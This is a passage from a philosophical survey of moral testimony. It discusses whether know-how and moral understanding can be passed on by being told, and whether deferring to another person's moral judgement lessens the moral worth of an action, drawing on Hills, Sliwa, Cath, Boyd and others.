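The second inference has the same form, but it is about how Jacinda Ardern, a former prime minister of New Zealand, will govern. If Stephanie knows how Ardern will govern and tells Hannah, then Hannah knows too, provided she understands and is entitled to believe what she hears. The juggling inference seems bad even with that proviso. Poston concludes that practical know-how is harder to transmit by testimony than other knowledge, and takes this to count against intellectualism. But his conclusion is a generalization that allows for exceptions, which the second premise of the moral argument does not.

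Peet offers an exception in *Testimonial Knowledge-How*. Sally, a tourist, wants to visit her favourite composer's house but doesn't know how to find it. She asks a passer-by, Mark, who knows where it is and tells her that it is the red house on Bond Street. Sally already knows how to get to Bond Street, so once she believes Mark, she knows how to find the house.

One could object that Sally has only learned how she *ought* to find the house. We sometimes use "knows how" in this sense. Someone watching figure skating with an expert can learn how one ought to do a triple salchow and still have no idea how to do one herself. Peet replies by changing the directions so that the only route Mark describes runs through a forbidden zone, where nobody is permitted to walk and trespassing harms other people. Sally can now find the house, even though she hasn't learned how she ought to reach it, or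 even how she may reach it. She has therefore gained the practical kind of know-how.

Hawley had also doubted that apparent cases like this would depend on trusting the speaker, since an insincere speaker can give someone an ability too. Peet answers with another variation, in which Mark has no idea where the composer lived. He sends Sally to a pretty red house he noticed on Bond Street, and by coincidence it is the right one. Sally will get there, but Peet thinks she doesn't *know how* to find the house, because her success would be a fluke. If so, her know-how in the original case does depend on Mark's reliability as a source.

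Poston had considered a similar example himself. John is an expert fisherman who can tie many knots but not the Bimini Twist, so he asks Sam, who tells him how. It seems that John now knows how to tie it. Poston's explanation is that Sam passes on only knowledge of how one *ought* to tie a Bimini Twist, and that John's general skill with knots does the rest. Peet has three objections:

- Suppose John could easily have asked someone who would have misled him. It is then doubtful that he knows how he ought to tie the knot, because he was lucky in his informant. He can still tie it intelligently and on purpose.
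- Poston's explanation depends on there being only one way to tie a Bimini Twist. When there are several ways to do something and some of them are impermissible, a person can learn how to do it without learning how she ought to, as Sally does in the forbidden-zone case.
- Some hearers have no general skill to draw on. Bill has never tied a knot. Someone he trusts tells him to fold a piece of string over itself, pass the end under the loop and pull it tight. If he follows all this, he knows how to tie an overhand knot.

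Poston could say that Bill already knew how to follow instructions and handle string. Peet replies that by this standard almost nothing would count as *new* know-how, including what people learn by practising. That seems right, but the moral argument faces a problem even if Poston wins the dispute about knots. John came to Sam unable to tie a Bimini Twist and left able to tie one, and in between Sam only told him something. A pessimist gains little by insisting that Sam transmitted only part of the resulting know-how.

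Many adults who want to know how to behave are in John's position. Suppose Eleanor's brother-in-law is tactful but has never met Ruth. If someone tells him that Ruth isn't religious and likes people to mention her husband by name, he will know much better how to talk to her.

### Why the cyclist can't just be told

Bicycles still seem different from Bond Street. Peet thinks this is because we usually assume a hearer has understood a simple statement, whereas instructions for riding a bicycle are hard to understand in full. They refer to sensations of balance that someone who has never ridden won't recognise. If Hannah fully understood the instructions, Peet says, she would know how to ride, even if her body couldn't yet do it. He compares her to a pianist who has lost her hands and still knows how to play.

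It is hard to believe this about Hannah. If she fell off at every attempt, most people would say that she didn't yet know how to ride, however well she had followed the lecture. But the point about instructions is a good one and applies to Ruth. "Give her some space" is sound advice, but someone who has never sat with a grieving person may not know how much space to give, or how to tell when Ruth has had too much.

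A different explanation comes from Cath, in *Intellectualism and Testimony*, who mentions that he doesn't know how to ride a bicycle himself. He questions an assumption in Poston's argument, that the teacher has the knowledge the learner wants and merely can't hand it over. Applied to juggling, his reasoning goes like this:

1. Stephanie knows how to juggle because she knows, of a certain method, "this is a way *I* can juggle", where "can" means "can in my normal physical state".
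2. For Hannah to know how to juggle, she would have to know the same sort of thing about herself, that this is a way *Hannah* can juggle in her normal physical state.
3. Hannah has never practised, so it is false that she can juggle that way in her normal physical state.
4. Nobody can know something false, so Stephanie doesn't know it either.

So Stephanie has no such truth to pass on. She can truthfully tell Hannah that this is a way Hannah could juggle *after practising*. Hannah can come to know that on Stephanie's word, but knowing it isn't the same as knowing how to juggle.

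Cath can also explain why telling is sometimes enough. Suppose you open a certain door by entering the code 4359 and pulling the handle up. Hannah can press buttons and pull handles, so this is already a way she can open the door. If Bill knows this and tells her, she then knows how to open it. The same is true of Sally, who could already walk to the red house before she knew it was the right one.

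The encyclopedia cites Ephraim Glick for a difficulty with this approach. Mary, a skilled swimmer, loses her memory and forgets how she is able to swim, though her physical state hasn't changed. Someone shows her a recording of herself swimming the day before and tells her, truly, that this is how she can swim in her present physical state. She now knows the truth she was supposed to need, but she would drown if you threw her into the pool. One could reply that if she would drown, she can't really swim in her present state. But then "state" has to include more than the condition of her body, and Cath would have to explain what else.

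Even if Glick's example refutes intellectualism, part of Cath's explanation survives. He notes that both sides can accept that words easily give us information but not abilities. All that remains of the second premise is that telling someone a method won't be enough if she lacks the abilities it calls for, though it may be enough if she already has them.

Whether someone can learn how to comfort Ruth by being told therefore depends on the person. "You can comfort her by sitting with her and letting her talk" may be true of the tactful brother-in-law, and if so, he learns how to comfort her by hearing it. But it may be false of Eleanor, who can't let anyone talk for long without suggesting a solution.

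### How you got it and what you can do with it

In *Social Epistemology and Knowing-How*, Cath connects this difference with our reasons for calling people knowledgeable. He starts from Edward Craig's 1990 argument that the concept of knowledge helps people pick out good informants. If you want to know whether there is a wolf north of the village, you look for someone who has been there recently. You care how she got her belief, because you can't check it yourself.

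Hawley pointed out that when we ask who knows *how* to do something, we often want someone to do it for us rather than teach us. Someone with a blocked drain, for example, usually wants a person who will clear it. Hawley calls this the client's situation. A client cares whether the plumber will succeed, and where he learned his trade matters to her mainly as evidence that he will.

Cath distinguishes two kinds of knowledge. *Upstream* knowledge depends on how the person came by her belief, for example whether she had good evidence or only made a lucky guess. *Downstream* knowledge depends on whether she is in a state that will reliably guide her to success. He thinks knowing that something is the case is typically upstream and knowing how to do something is typically downstream, though both have exceptions.

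Suppose Stephanie asks her housemate Katrina whether there is milk in the fridge, and Katrina correctly says yes. If Stephanie finds out that Katrina got this from an unreliable third housemate, she can reasonably doubt that Katrina knew it. But if Stephanie asks whether Katrina knows how to juggle, and Katrina then juggles for a good while, how Katrina learned hardly seems to matter to whether she knows how.

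Cath's best-known example of this pattern involves a man called Charlie, who learns to change a light bulb from a do-it-yourself guide. Its disgruntled author had filled it with false instructions, but a computer error at the printers replaced the entry on light bulbs, in Charlie's copy only, with text that happened to be correct. Cath thinks Charlie knows how to change a light bulb even though he was very lucky, but other philosophers are unsure. If Peet is right that Sally doesn't know how to find the house when Mark is merely trying to mislead her, then the origin of know-how sometimes matters too, and the contrast is probably one of degree.

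Cath then applies the distinction to morality, in remarks that he calls "obviously very preliminary". He suggests that when we say someone understands why eating meat is wrong, we are often mainly interested in whether she has downstream knowledge, such as whether she can explain why it is wrong and work out the answers to similar questions. Hills treats these abilities as essential to moral understanding. If Cath is right, that would explain why testimony can't easily provide such understanding, and why a person could have it despite some luck in how she got it, just as Charlie may know how to change a light bulb despite the luck involved. Cath suspects, though, that much moral knowledge can't be analysed as knowledge of how to do something.

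This proposal supports pessimism less than it may seem to. On Cath's account, the difficulty belongs to practical knowledge in general and isn't a "peculiar quirk" of morality. Someone who accepts a moral verdict without gaining the abilities that go with understanding it would be in much the same position as Tim with his skiing books.

The distinction also doesn't show that Eleanor gains no downstream knowledge from her friend, because whether she has it depends on which abilities we are asking about. She now has a true belief that will reliably lead her to order the mushroom risotto instead of the steak, which is all she needs for ordering dinner. But she may lack a state that would help her explain her choice or decide whether to buy leather shoes.

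Cath adds that we can approach a wise person as clients as well as inquirers, hoping that she will do something good for us or with us. Eleanor could ask her sister to come along to Ruth's house. Ruth would be better off, and Eleanor wouldn't have to adopt any moral belief on her sister's word.

### Which parts of morality are like cycling

The comparison with cycling works best where acting well depends on perception, timing and tone, as it does in comforting Ruth, apologising to someone you have hurt, or telling a friend that his novel isn't ready to send out. People can describe how to do these things well, but a listener who lacks the abilities won't get them from the description and will probably have to practise. The comparison also fits the ability to recognise that a new case is relevantly like an old one, which is hard to set out in instructions.

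The comparison with riding a bicycle works badly for verdicts such as "eating meat is wrong" or "you promised him, so you have to go". These are propositions, and ordinary adults usually need no new skill to act on them. Declining a steak is more like entering a door code than like riding a bicycle. It may take willpower, but people who lack the willpower to do something can still know how to do it. Since verdicts like these are the usual examples of pure moral testimony, the know-how argument mostly doesn't apply to the cases that started the debate.

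The comparison also gives the wrong explanation of why cases like Eleanor's seem odd. If Tim expects to be able to ski after reading two books, his mistake is to think that reading can teach him. People who are uneasy about Eleanor usually think that she should have considered the question herself, not that her friend's remark will fail to change her belief or what she orders. An argument about what words can convey doesn't explain why she should have considered it herself.

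Even where skill matters most, a person without it can learn something useful from testimony. Eleanor may not know that she patronises people when they are upset until her sister tells her. Believing her sister won't make Eleanor good at comforting Ruth by this evening, but she will know what to work on, and in the meantime she can bring Ruth some soup and avoid giving advice.

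## Moral understanding and whether it can be handed over

Eleanor can order dinner on her friend's word, but she would have to ask her friend again to find out about leather shoes or eggs. On Hills's view, she lacks *moral understanding*, a grasp of why the claim is true.

### Six abilities

Hills uses *p* for a moral claim and *q* for the reason it is true. To understand why *p*, you must believe *p* and believe that *q* is why *p*, and both beliefs must be true. You also need six abilities, which are easiest to see in an example.

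Daniel promises his neighbour, Mrs Ortiz, a lift to the hospital on Friday. That morning a friend offers him a ticket to the cricket, so he goes to the cricket, and Mrs Ortiz misses her appointment. Let *p* be that it was wrong of Daniel to go, and *q* that he had promised her a lift and she was counting on it. Someone who understands why *p* can, in suitable circumstances:

1. Follow another person's explanation of why *p*. If you tell her that Mrs Ortiz had turned down a lift from her son, she sees how that makes things worse.
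2. Explain why *p* in her own words. She might say that Mrs Ortiz stopped looking for another way to get there because Daniel had said he would take her.
3. Draw the conclusion *p* from *q*. If she hears only what Daniel promised and where he went, she can work out that going was wrong, or probably wrong.
4. Draw a similar conclusion from similar reasons. If a man told his daughter he would be at her school play and then stayed in the pub, she can tell that this was wrong too.
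5. Supply *q* when given *p*. If she hears that it was wrong of Daniel to go to the cricket, she picks out the promise as the reason, and not the price of the ticket.
6. Supply the reason in a similar case. If she hears that it was wrong of a babysitter to cancel at seven o'clock to go to a party, she can say why.

In her 2009 article, Hills thought that each of these abilities was necessary for moral understanding, and suspected that together they might be sufficient for anyone with the right beliefs.

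Suppose Daniel has a five-year-old niece, Joan. She hears her mother say that what Uncle Daniel did was wrong, and she believes it but has no idea why it was wrong.

Her six-year-old brother Karl asks why it was wrong, and his mother says it was because Daniel had promised. Karl now believes both *p* and, roughly, that *q* is why *p*. He can give the right answer when asked, but when his mother asks him to put it another way, he just repeats "because he *promised*". He thinks it would have been just as bad if Daniel's car had broken down, and he sees nothing wrong with what the father in the pub did, since that father said "I'll be there" but never used the word "promise".

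Their mother has all six abilities. She can also tell Karl why the broken-down car makes a difference, though she may have to try several times.

Hills gives an adult version of the Karl example. Mary has thought about vegetarianism for years, and she tells Eleanor that eating meat is wrong because modern farming is cruel. Eleanor believes her. Hills accepts that Eleanor now knows why eating meat is wrong, but Eleanor still can't say what follows about fish, or about animals kept in better conditions. Hills thinks people usually have to acquire such abilities by practice, as they do with know-how. She thinks understanding is worth the effort partly because it lets you judge new cases correctly when there is nobody to ask.

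### Knowing why and understanding why

If Hills is right about Karl and Eleanor, you can know why something is wrong without understanding why. This seems to fit ordinary speech, since "Eleanor knows why eating meat is wrong, but she doesn't understand why" sounds fine, and many languages have separate words for knowing and understanding, such as *wissen* and *verstehen* in German.

Knowing why may demand more than this, though. Howell points out that knowing why takes abilities too, and Cath reads Hopkins as tying moral knowledge of this kind to abilities much like those on Hills's list. Suppose Karl would have accepted "because he was wearing a hat" just as readily, and could draw no conclusion from either reason. We would hesitate to say that he knew why Daniel's act was wrong. Perhaps knowing why takes some of these abilities and understanding why takes more, so the difference is one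 of degree.

Hills could accept much of this. In her survey, she says the most significant question is whether understanding differs from ordinary propositional knowledge in ways that affect what we can get from testimony. A large difference of degree might be enough to affect that.

Hills also argues that, conversely, you can understand why something is true without knowing why. Suppose your school has received a batch of wildly inaccurate history textbooks, and by chance you have the only accurate one. You read that Stalin was responsible for the deaths of millions and conclude that he was evil. Hills thinks you don't know that he killed millions, since you could easily have picked up another copy and believed something false, and so you don't know why he was evil. But she thinks you do understand why, because you have the right reason, can draw the right conclusion from it, and can do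 the same in similar cases.

Sliwa (2017), in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, replies by separating the *capacity* for moral understanding from particular *achievements* of it. Colour vision is a capacity, and seeing that this apple is red is an achievement. You can use a capacity properly, form a true belief, and still fall short of the achievement. Suppose you look at a red, apple-shaped box and believe there is a red apple in front of you, and there happens to be one hidden inside. Your eyes are working and your belief is true, but you don't see the apple. Similarly, the pupil with the lucky textbook shows that she has the capacity for moral understanding, and Sliwa thinks this is why we are inclined to credit her with understanding, but it doesn't follow that she understands why Stalin was evil.

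Sliwa also points out that "I understand why Stalin was evil, and I don't know why Stalin was evil" sounds like a contradiction. Hills says that it is merely an unusual thing to say, but unusual sentences, such as Sliwa's example "The queen wears a hat made of pickles," don't generally sound wrong in this way. Saying that "understands" only suggests "knows" doesn't help either, because a speaker can cancel a suggestion. Someone who says she ate some of the cookies suggests that she left a few, but she can add that she ate them all. Adding "but he doesn't know why" to "John understands why killing is wrong" still sounds bad. Sliwa cites studies by Daniel Wilkenfeld, Dillon Plunkett and Tania Lombrozo, who found no evidence that people attribute understanding more readily than knowledge in cases of luck.

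Sliwa seems to have the stronger argument here. The pupil's luck concerns a historical fact. She clearly understands why anyone who killed millions of people *would* be evil, and a misprinted textbook wouldn't undermine that. But Hills can give up the claim about luck without losing much, because the complaint about Eleanor never depended on it. Eleanor has a reliable friend, and her problem is that she can't use what she knows for anything except deciding what to eat.

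### Whether understanding is just more knowledge

Sliwa thinks that Eleanor's trouble, too, is a lack of knowledge. On her account, you understand why *p* if and only if you know *enough* about why *p*. Mary knows that farm animals may live in crowded and filthy stalls, that farmers separate them from their young, that many are terrified on the way to slaughter, and that the industry can also be cruel to its workers. Eleanor knows that farming is cruel but has only a vague idea of what that involves. Hills would say that Mary *grasps* something that Eleanor merely assents to. According to Sliwa, both women have the same attitude, knowledge, but Mary has much more of it.

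To make this work, Sliwa needs a way to say how much somebody knows. She suggests looking at which possibilities a person can tell apart and rule out, since facts are hard to count. It is unclear, for example, how many facts you learn when you hear that it was a dark and stormy night. By her measure, two people can hear and believe the same words but learn different amounts. Suppose a doctor tells two people that their friend died of small cell carcinoma of the lung. One has no medical training, and she can now rule out a car crash and a heart attack. The other is a doctor, and he can also rule out large cell carcinoma, which she had never heard of.

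Sliwa can therefore explain the six abilities as a result of knowing a lot, whereas Hills treats them as part of what understanding is. On Sliwa's view, Eleanor can't answer the question about fish because she knows so little about what makes farming cruel. Sliwa can also explain why "she knows why but doesn't understand why" can be true, since how much knowledge is enough for understanding depends on the context. Similarly, a drawer can count as empty when the alternative is a drawer full of junk, but not when the alternative is a vacuum chamber. Eleanor doesn't know enough when she is compared with Mary. You might say over dinner that you understand why smoking causes lung cancer, but decide not to say so at a conference of lung specialists.

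The philosopher Stephen Grimm objects to views of this kind. Suppose a friend takes you through a mathematical proof, and you accept each step because you trust her. You ask how one step leads to the next, and you accept her answer on trust too. You could go on like this indefinitely and never see *how* the theorem follows. If understanding were only more knowledge, more testimony should eventually supply it.

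Sliwa answers that testimony is worse at passing on knowledge than this objection assumes. Sometimes the speaker doesn't have the words. An art historian may know exactly which shade of blue a painter used but be unable to describe it precisely. Before "stalking" became a common term in the early 1990s, a victim might have known very well how someone was wronging her but been unable to convey it fully. Sometimes the hearer falls short, because you can believe that a sentence is true without knowing what truth it expresses, as the person nodding along to the proof may do.

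Karl is a good test of this dispute. The things he doesn't know seem easy to state, for instance that a breakdown can excuse you and that "I'll be there" can count as a promise. His mother can tell him both, but the next day he will probably go wrong over something she didn't mention, such as a promise to keep quiet about a friend who is in danger. Sliwa can say that he still lacks knowledge, and she accepts that sometimes no finite amount of testimony would be enough. In that case, she and Hills agree that one remark from a friend usually leaves the hearer well short of understanding. They still disagree about why, and about whether a great deal of testimony could ever produce understanding. Sliwa thinks Eleanor could come to understand why eating meat is wrong after many conversations with Mary over several weeks. Hills would presumably attribute any success to the practice Eleanor got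 while they talked.

Sliwa gives two examples against the idea that moral understanding is special because it requires you to draw the moral conclusion yourself. Yasmin half remembers a documentary she heard while driving, which mentioned that farming is cruel, and she infers that eating meat is wrong. She drew the conclusion herself, but she hardly understands why it is true compared with the well-informed animal rights activists whose group she is joining. Samir has a bad feeling about his best friend's new boyfriend, whom he has just met. He appreciates the case for honesty and the risk to the friendship, but he can't decide how to weigh them. An adviser he trusts tells him that the reasons for telling the truth are stronger. Sliwa thinks that Samir now understands why he should tell the truth, even though he needed help to draw that conclusion.

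The example of Yasmin is more convincing than Samir's, because the weighing was the hard part of his problem. If another friend has a bad boyfriend but the stakes are slightly different, Samir may have to call his adviser again.

### People who can't explain themselves

Five of Hills's six abilities involve giving explanations or drawing conclusions, and the other involves following somebody else's explanation. Sliwa thinks this account of moral understanding is too narrow. She describes Julie, who is honest and kind and reliably does the right thing because she responds to whatever makes it right. If you ask Julie to justify herself, she shrugs and says that it would be unkind not to help. She is no good at abstract cases either. But if you go to her about a quarrelsome relative who will be at the family reunion, she listens, asks who else will be there and how these rows usually go, and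 helps you see a way you hadn't thought of to avoid a scene. It would be strange to say that Julie has no moral understanding.

Sliwa's other example is George Orwell's account of a hanging in Burma. On the way to the gallows the prisoner stepped aside to avoid a puddle, and Orwell wrote that until that moment he had never realised what it means to destroy a healthy, conscious man. He came to understand something about capital punishment by watching rather than by reasoning. Sliwa concludes that the capacity for moral understanding is simply the ability to acquire moral knowledge, whether by reasoning, perception, imagination or emotion, and to some extent by listening to other people.

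Hills could say that "it would be unkind not to help" is a short explanation. But if an explanation that thin is enough, Karl's "because he promised" is probably enough too. It seems better to admit that people can show their understanding in what they notice and do, and that the six abilities are good evidence of it in people who like to explain their reasons.

Laura Callahan also argues that the usual accounts of moral understanding are too intellectual, but she does so to defend pessimism. In *Moral Testimony: A Re-Conceived Understanding Explanation* (2018), she expands the notion of understanding to include responding to the reasons in one's feelings and motivation, as well as grasping them intellectually. A man might have all six abilities and discuss promises fluently, but feel nothing at the thought of Mrs Ortiz waiting by the window in her coat and see no point in apologising to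 her. He would fully understand why Daniel acted wrongly on Hills's account, but only partly on Callahan's.

Slome (2021), in *Moral Testimony and Re-Conceived Understanding*, says Callahan claims that this explains what is wrong with moral deference better than the traditional accounts do. An example from Mogensen, quoted in *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, suggests why it might. Danielle's friend tells her that a war is unjust and why, and Danielle takes her word for all of it. Her dependence on her friend looks no better than if she had heard only the verdict. If understanding were just having the reasons, it would be unclear what Danielle still lacks. Callahan can say that the reasons don't yet mean anything to her.

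Slome's paper replies to Callahan and rejects her explanation. Apart from Slome's objections, the explanation seems to face two difficulties. First, people who work out a moral truth for themselves can also be unmoved by it. Hills remarks in another context that someone might "just see" that helping the needy is right and not care all that much. Second, the man who feels nothing for Mrs Ortiz clearly has something wrong with him, but it isn't clear that the fault is in his *understanding*, since we could just as well say that he understands and doesn't care.

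### Hearers who already have most of the reasons

Karl's case makes moral understanding look hard to pass on because Karl is only six. If you told an ordinary adult that it was wrong of Daniel to go to the cricket because he had promised his neighbour a lift, she would understand at once, since she already knows what promises are for.

Kenneth Boyd builds an account of testimony on this sort of case in *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*. He calls testimony *cooperative* when what the hearer already grasps plays a significant part in explaining and justifying what she comes to believe. The word suggests two people working through the reasons together, and that would be one way of doing it, but neither of them has to intend anything of the kind. Boyd's conditions are these:

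- The speaker tells the hearer that *p* because *q*.
- The hearer already grasps why some related moral claim is true, and her reasons include *q* or something close to it.
- The hearer regards the speaker as trustworthy, at least implicitly.

When these conditions hold, Boyd says, the speaker's testimony is the *source* of the hearer's understanding of why *p*. The new claim fits into a structure of reasons she already has.

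In one of Boyd's examples, Sarah knows that she shouldn't hit her sister Tabitha to win an argument, because it would hurt her. She has never considered that the same is true of her brother, and she hits him to get a toy. Her mother tells her that hitting your brother is just as wrong as hitting your sister. In another example, Sascha believes it is wrong to eat intelligent animals, but he orders cuttlefish at a restaurant. His sister Audrey tells him that he shouldn't eat them because they are really smart. Boyd thinks that Sarah and Sascha both come to understand through testimony why they shouldn't do what they were doing.

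Boyd contrasts them with Sam, a character of Sliwa's, who sees a child drowning in a lake and can't decide whether saving her is worth ruining his new suit. Sam rings a friend, who tells him to save the child. Sam has none of the background we would expect an adult to have, so he relies almost entirely on his friend's judgement. Boyd grants that something is wrong with this kind of deference, but claims that not all moral testimony is like that.

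One objection is that Sarah and Sascha work out the reasons for themselves after being prompted. Boyd considers a logic student stuck on a proof of De Morgan's theorems. Her professor suggests a *reductio*, which means assuming the opposite and deriving a contradiction. The student finds the proof this way and now understands why the theorems are true. The professor's remark *caused* her understanding but didn't justify it. Even if the professor hadn't been listening and had said the first thing that came into her head, the student would understand the theorems just as well. Boyd thinks Sarah is different because she relies on her mother's judgement. If she stopped trusting her mother on moral questions, she would lose both her belief about hitting her brother and her understanding.

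This is hard to believe about Sarah. She already knew that hitting Tabitha was wrong because it hurt, and now that her mother has drawn her attention to her brother, she can see that he is crying. She no longer depends on her mother, so deciding later that her mother was a poor judge of right and wrong would give her no reason to start hitting him again. Sascha might well change his mind about cuttlefish if he stopped trusting Audrey, but only because he depends on her for the claim that cuttlefish are intelligent, which is a question for zoologists. Boyd replies, correctly, that Audrey makes a moral claim as well as an empirical one, but Sascha could have managed without the moral claim.

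Boyd needs someone whose understanding continues to rest on the speaker's *moral* judgement. Samir may be the best candidate, since he would be unsure again if he lost confidence in his adviser. But that is also a reason to doubt that he understood why he should tell the truth.

### Transmission and propagation

In *Moral Testimony: Transmission versus Propagation*, Hills distinguishes two methods of teaching. In *transmission*, the classic kind of learning from testimony, the pupil believes what the teacher says and gains second-hand knowledge. *Propagation* gives the pupil first-hand knowledge. The logic student seems to be a clear case of propagation, and Sarah is one too if the objection to Boyd is right.

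This distinction removes some of the apparent disagreement. Jones and Schroeter (2014) report that Hills accepts that testimony can transfer knowledge of moral reasons and denies only that it can transfer understanding. She can use the idea of propagation to add that speech helps people understand moral truths all the time, by getting them to see the reasons. Once they see them, they no longer have to take anyone's word for the conclusion.

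Sliwa's "secondhand understanding" doesn't fit neatly on either side. Suppose a friend you trust tells you that a remark was ableist. If you have never come across the notion of ableism, you learn little more than that the remark was bad in some way. But if you know something about the difficulties disabled people face, and just weren't alert enough to notice this instance yourself, Sliwa thinks you can learn from your friend both that the remark was wrong and why. You still rely on her judgement that this was an instance, so it isn't quite propagation. But you also contribute a good deal of your own understanding, which someone like Joan couldn't do. Sliwa says that testimony can extend the moral understanding we already have but can't create it from nothing.

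Karl's mother will probably use both methods. She can tell him now that Daniel was wrong, then ask him after supper how long he thinks Mrs Ortiz waited and whether she would have booked a taxi if Daniel had said nothing. Karl doesn't have to suspend judgement about his uncle in the meantime.

### Whether Eleanor should have refused to take her friend's word

Suppose that understanding is better than mere knowledge, and that Eleanor can't get it just by believing her friend. It doesn't follow that she shouldn't believe her friend, because she may still be able to gain understanding in another way, just as someone who takes the bus can still get fit by going for a run afterwards. The argument needs a further premise, that deferring makes Eleanor lose understanding she has or keeps her from gaining understanding she otherwise would.

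The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell has argued that the value of moral understanding may show that we shouldn't *settle* for what others tell us about morality, but not that we shouldn't *accept* it. If Eleanor doesn't yet understand why eating meat is wrong, she has no understanding to lose by accepting that it is. She can keep thinking about it, and should find this easier if she already knows the answer. If she does understand why, hearing the same thing from someone reliable won't make her forget the reasons, and it may protect her from doubts that would have led her to give up a true belief. McShane similarly argues in *Moral Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2018) that relying on moral testimony is compatible with the ideal of having and using moral understanding.

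Hills can reply that her ideal is to *use* your understanding in making up your mind. Once Eleanor has accepted her friend's verdict, she can't reach it for the first time by her own efforts. But she can still come to hold it for her own reasons, as a student who has looked up a theorem can still prove it. Unless working out the verdict before being told it has some special value, it is hard to see what she has lost.

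Hills also argues that it can be rational to aim to exercise your own understanding and forgo knowledge you could get from someone else. That would make it reasonable for Eleanor to say "don't tell me, I want to think about it", as people do with crosswords. But the argument doesn't show that she would do anything wrong by listening.

A more worrying possibility is that people stop thinking once they have the answer. After weeks of wondering about meat, Eleanor may stop once her friend has settled the matter. Or she may look for reasons and accept a bad one because it supports the conclusion she already holds. How often this happens is an empirical question, and having the answer can also improve people's thinking. Two of Hills's own six abilities consist in finding the right explanation for a verdict you already have, and a reliable friend can supply plenty of verdicts to practise on. Knowing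 the verdict can also keep you from accepting a bad explanation, just as a pupil who has seen the answer to a sum can tell that her working has gone wrong.

Hills allows some adults to defer on moral questions, and compares people who lack full moral understanding with people who lack temperance. A temperate person would have one glass of wine and stop. Some people who aren't yet temperate should try to do the same, because they will manage it and get better at it. Others will fail and shouldn't try. Likewise, some people should practise judging moral questions for themselves, perhaps with advice, and others would do better to find someone who can tell them what to do.

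If Eleanor takes her friend's word tonight and reads about farming at the weekend, Hills has little reason to object. Hills would have more reason if Eleanor were still ringing her friend about shoes and eggs in ten years' time, but nothing her friend told her on the first evening would have stopped her from practising in the meantime.

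## Acting well and having good character on someone else's word

If Eleanor's friend is right about meat, Eleanor does the right thing when she orders the mushroom risotto, and she may know that it is right. Several pessimists accept both points but think that either she deserves less than full credit for her choice or her character falls short in some way.

They may mean only that deferring falls short of an ideal or, more strongly, that Eleanor ought not to have deferred. An argument for the first claim can easily sound like an argument for the second.

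### Three shopkeepers

Kant compared two shopkeepers who give their customers the correct change, one because it is his duty and the other because it is good for business. He thought only the first man's action has *moral worth*, the credit due to a right action done for the reasons that make it right.

Hills adds a third shopkeeper, who gives the correct change only because someone told him that doing so is right. He isn't greedy, and he may be well-meaning. But on her view he still earns no moral worth:

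1. An action has moral worth only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right.
2. What makes it right to give the correct change is something like the fact that the money belongs to the customer.
3. The third shopkeeper acts on what someone told him, not on that fact.
4. So his action is right but has no moral worth.

Howell thinks arguments like this misdescribe people who defer. Suppose Sally and Bobby both learn from their priest that lying is wrong. Bobby tells the truth because the priest said that lying is wrong, while Sally tells the truth because lying is wrong. Now that she knows this, she can act on it without thinking about the priest. Howell thinks Sally's attitude is more natural and that she acts for the right reason.

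A pessimist can reply that the wrongness of lying isn't one of the things that *make* lying wrong. Perhaps lying is wrong because it manipulates people, and Sally doesn't have that in mind. But the same objection applies to Kant's first shopkeeper, whose reason, "it's my duty", doesn't refer to the customer's money either. Hills could say that the first shopkeeper grasps why it is his duty and the third doesn't. That isn't part of the example, though, and plenty of honest people have never asked themselves why they should give the correct change.

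It may help to treat moral worth as a matter of degree. Arpaly (2002), in *Moral Worth*, uses the term more broadly than Kant, for the extent to which an action speaks well of the person who does it. The third shopkeeper gives up money he could have kept, only because he believes keeping it would be wrong. That surely speaks well of him, even if it would speak better of him to see what the customer would lose.

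### Following the doctor's advice

In *Saints, heroes, sages, and villains*, Markovits (2012) holds roughly that an action is morally worthy if and only if the person performs it for the reasons why it is right. This is very close to the first premise of the argument against the third shopkeeper, but Markovits thinks that acting on moral testimony can be morally worthy, at least sometimes.

Her argument, as Hills reports it, is that the right thing for you to do depends on your evidence. If a doctor has good evidence that a medicine will be the most effective, she has good reason to prescribe it, even if it turns out to have unexpected side effects. When she tells me to take it, I have good reason to take it. If I take it for that reason and with decent motives, I seem to have done the right thing for the right reason. A person who follows a reliable moral adviser could say the same.

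Hills answers that this makes it hard to tell the doctor and the patient apart. The doctor responds to facts about the medicine, while the patient responds to the doctor. We mark this difference by saying that the doctor has medical expertise. In the moral case, Hills says that the adviser is virtuous and acts with moral worth, while the person who follows her advice does not. She doesn't see how Markovits could recognise this difference.

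Markovits may be able to say that both actions have moral worth but that the adviser is wiser. She argues that no single account covers everything we morally admire in people, and she treats saintliness, heroism and sagacity as separate ideals.

The comparison with medicine has another weakness. Whether I should swallow an unfamiliar pill plausibly depends on what my doctor has told me, but the customer is owed her two pounds whatever anyone has told the shopkeeper. So the testimony looks like his evidence that handing over the money is right, not part of what makes it right. Markovits's argument works better for someone who is unsure what to do and would be reckless to act without advice. Samir, who couldn't weigh honesty against the risk to his friendship, is closer to the patient than the shopkeeper is.

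A person who defers may earn less credit than someone who sees the reasons for himself, but the claim that he earns none is hard to defend. Even if he earned none, it wouldn't follow that he should have ignored the advice and risked short-changing people.

### Knowledge that you may not use

Robert Hopkins's norm against using moral testimony applies before Eleanor acts. On his account, she has no right to a moral belief unless she grasps its moral grounds herself. Hills reports that he considers this a moral requirement, not a requirement of rationality. Hopkins calls this sort of view *unusability* pessimism, in contrast to *unavailability* pessimism, which denies that testimony can give her moral knowledge at all.

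Some familiar norms stop people from using what they know. Suppose a witness blurts out that the defendant has confessed, and the judge instructs the jury to disregard it. A juror may now know that the defendant is guilty, but she isn't allowed to convict him on that basis. This doesn't seem paradoxical, because the rule protects the fairness of the trial system, which matters more than one correct verdict. Hopkins's norm would be easier to accept if we knew what it protects.

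It is also unclear what the norm requires of Eleanor. If she already believes her friend and knows that eating meat is wrong, the norm can't sensibly require her to order the steak as if she didn't know. Perhaps it forbids her to form the belief in the first place. In that case, she has to treat the question as open, although someone she trusts has just answered it. She could still order the risotto as a precaution, deferring to her friend in action but not in belief. That seems sensible, but then the norm makes no difference to what she eats.

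### Gillian's e-readers

Reisner and Van Weelden (2015), in *Moral Reasons for Moral Beliefs*, test pessimism with the case of someone who has no time to think. Gillian, a first mate on pleasure cruises, runs aground on an island whose inhabitants are at war with each other and with all visitors. She meets one of them and hears more coming. Shooting him is her only way to get away with little risk to her life, but he may mean her no harm. She wants to do what is morally right but has no idea what that is, and she expects to face more decisions like this before she escapes the island.

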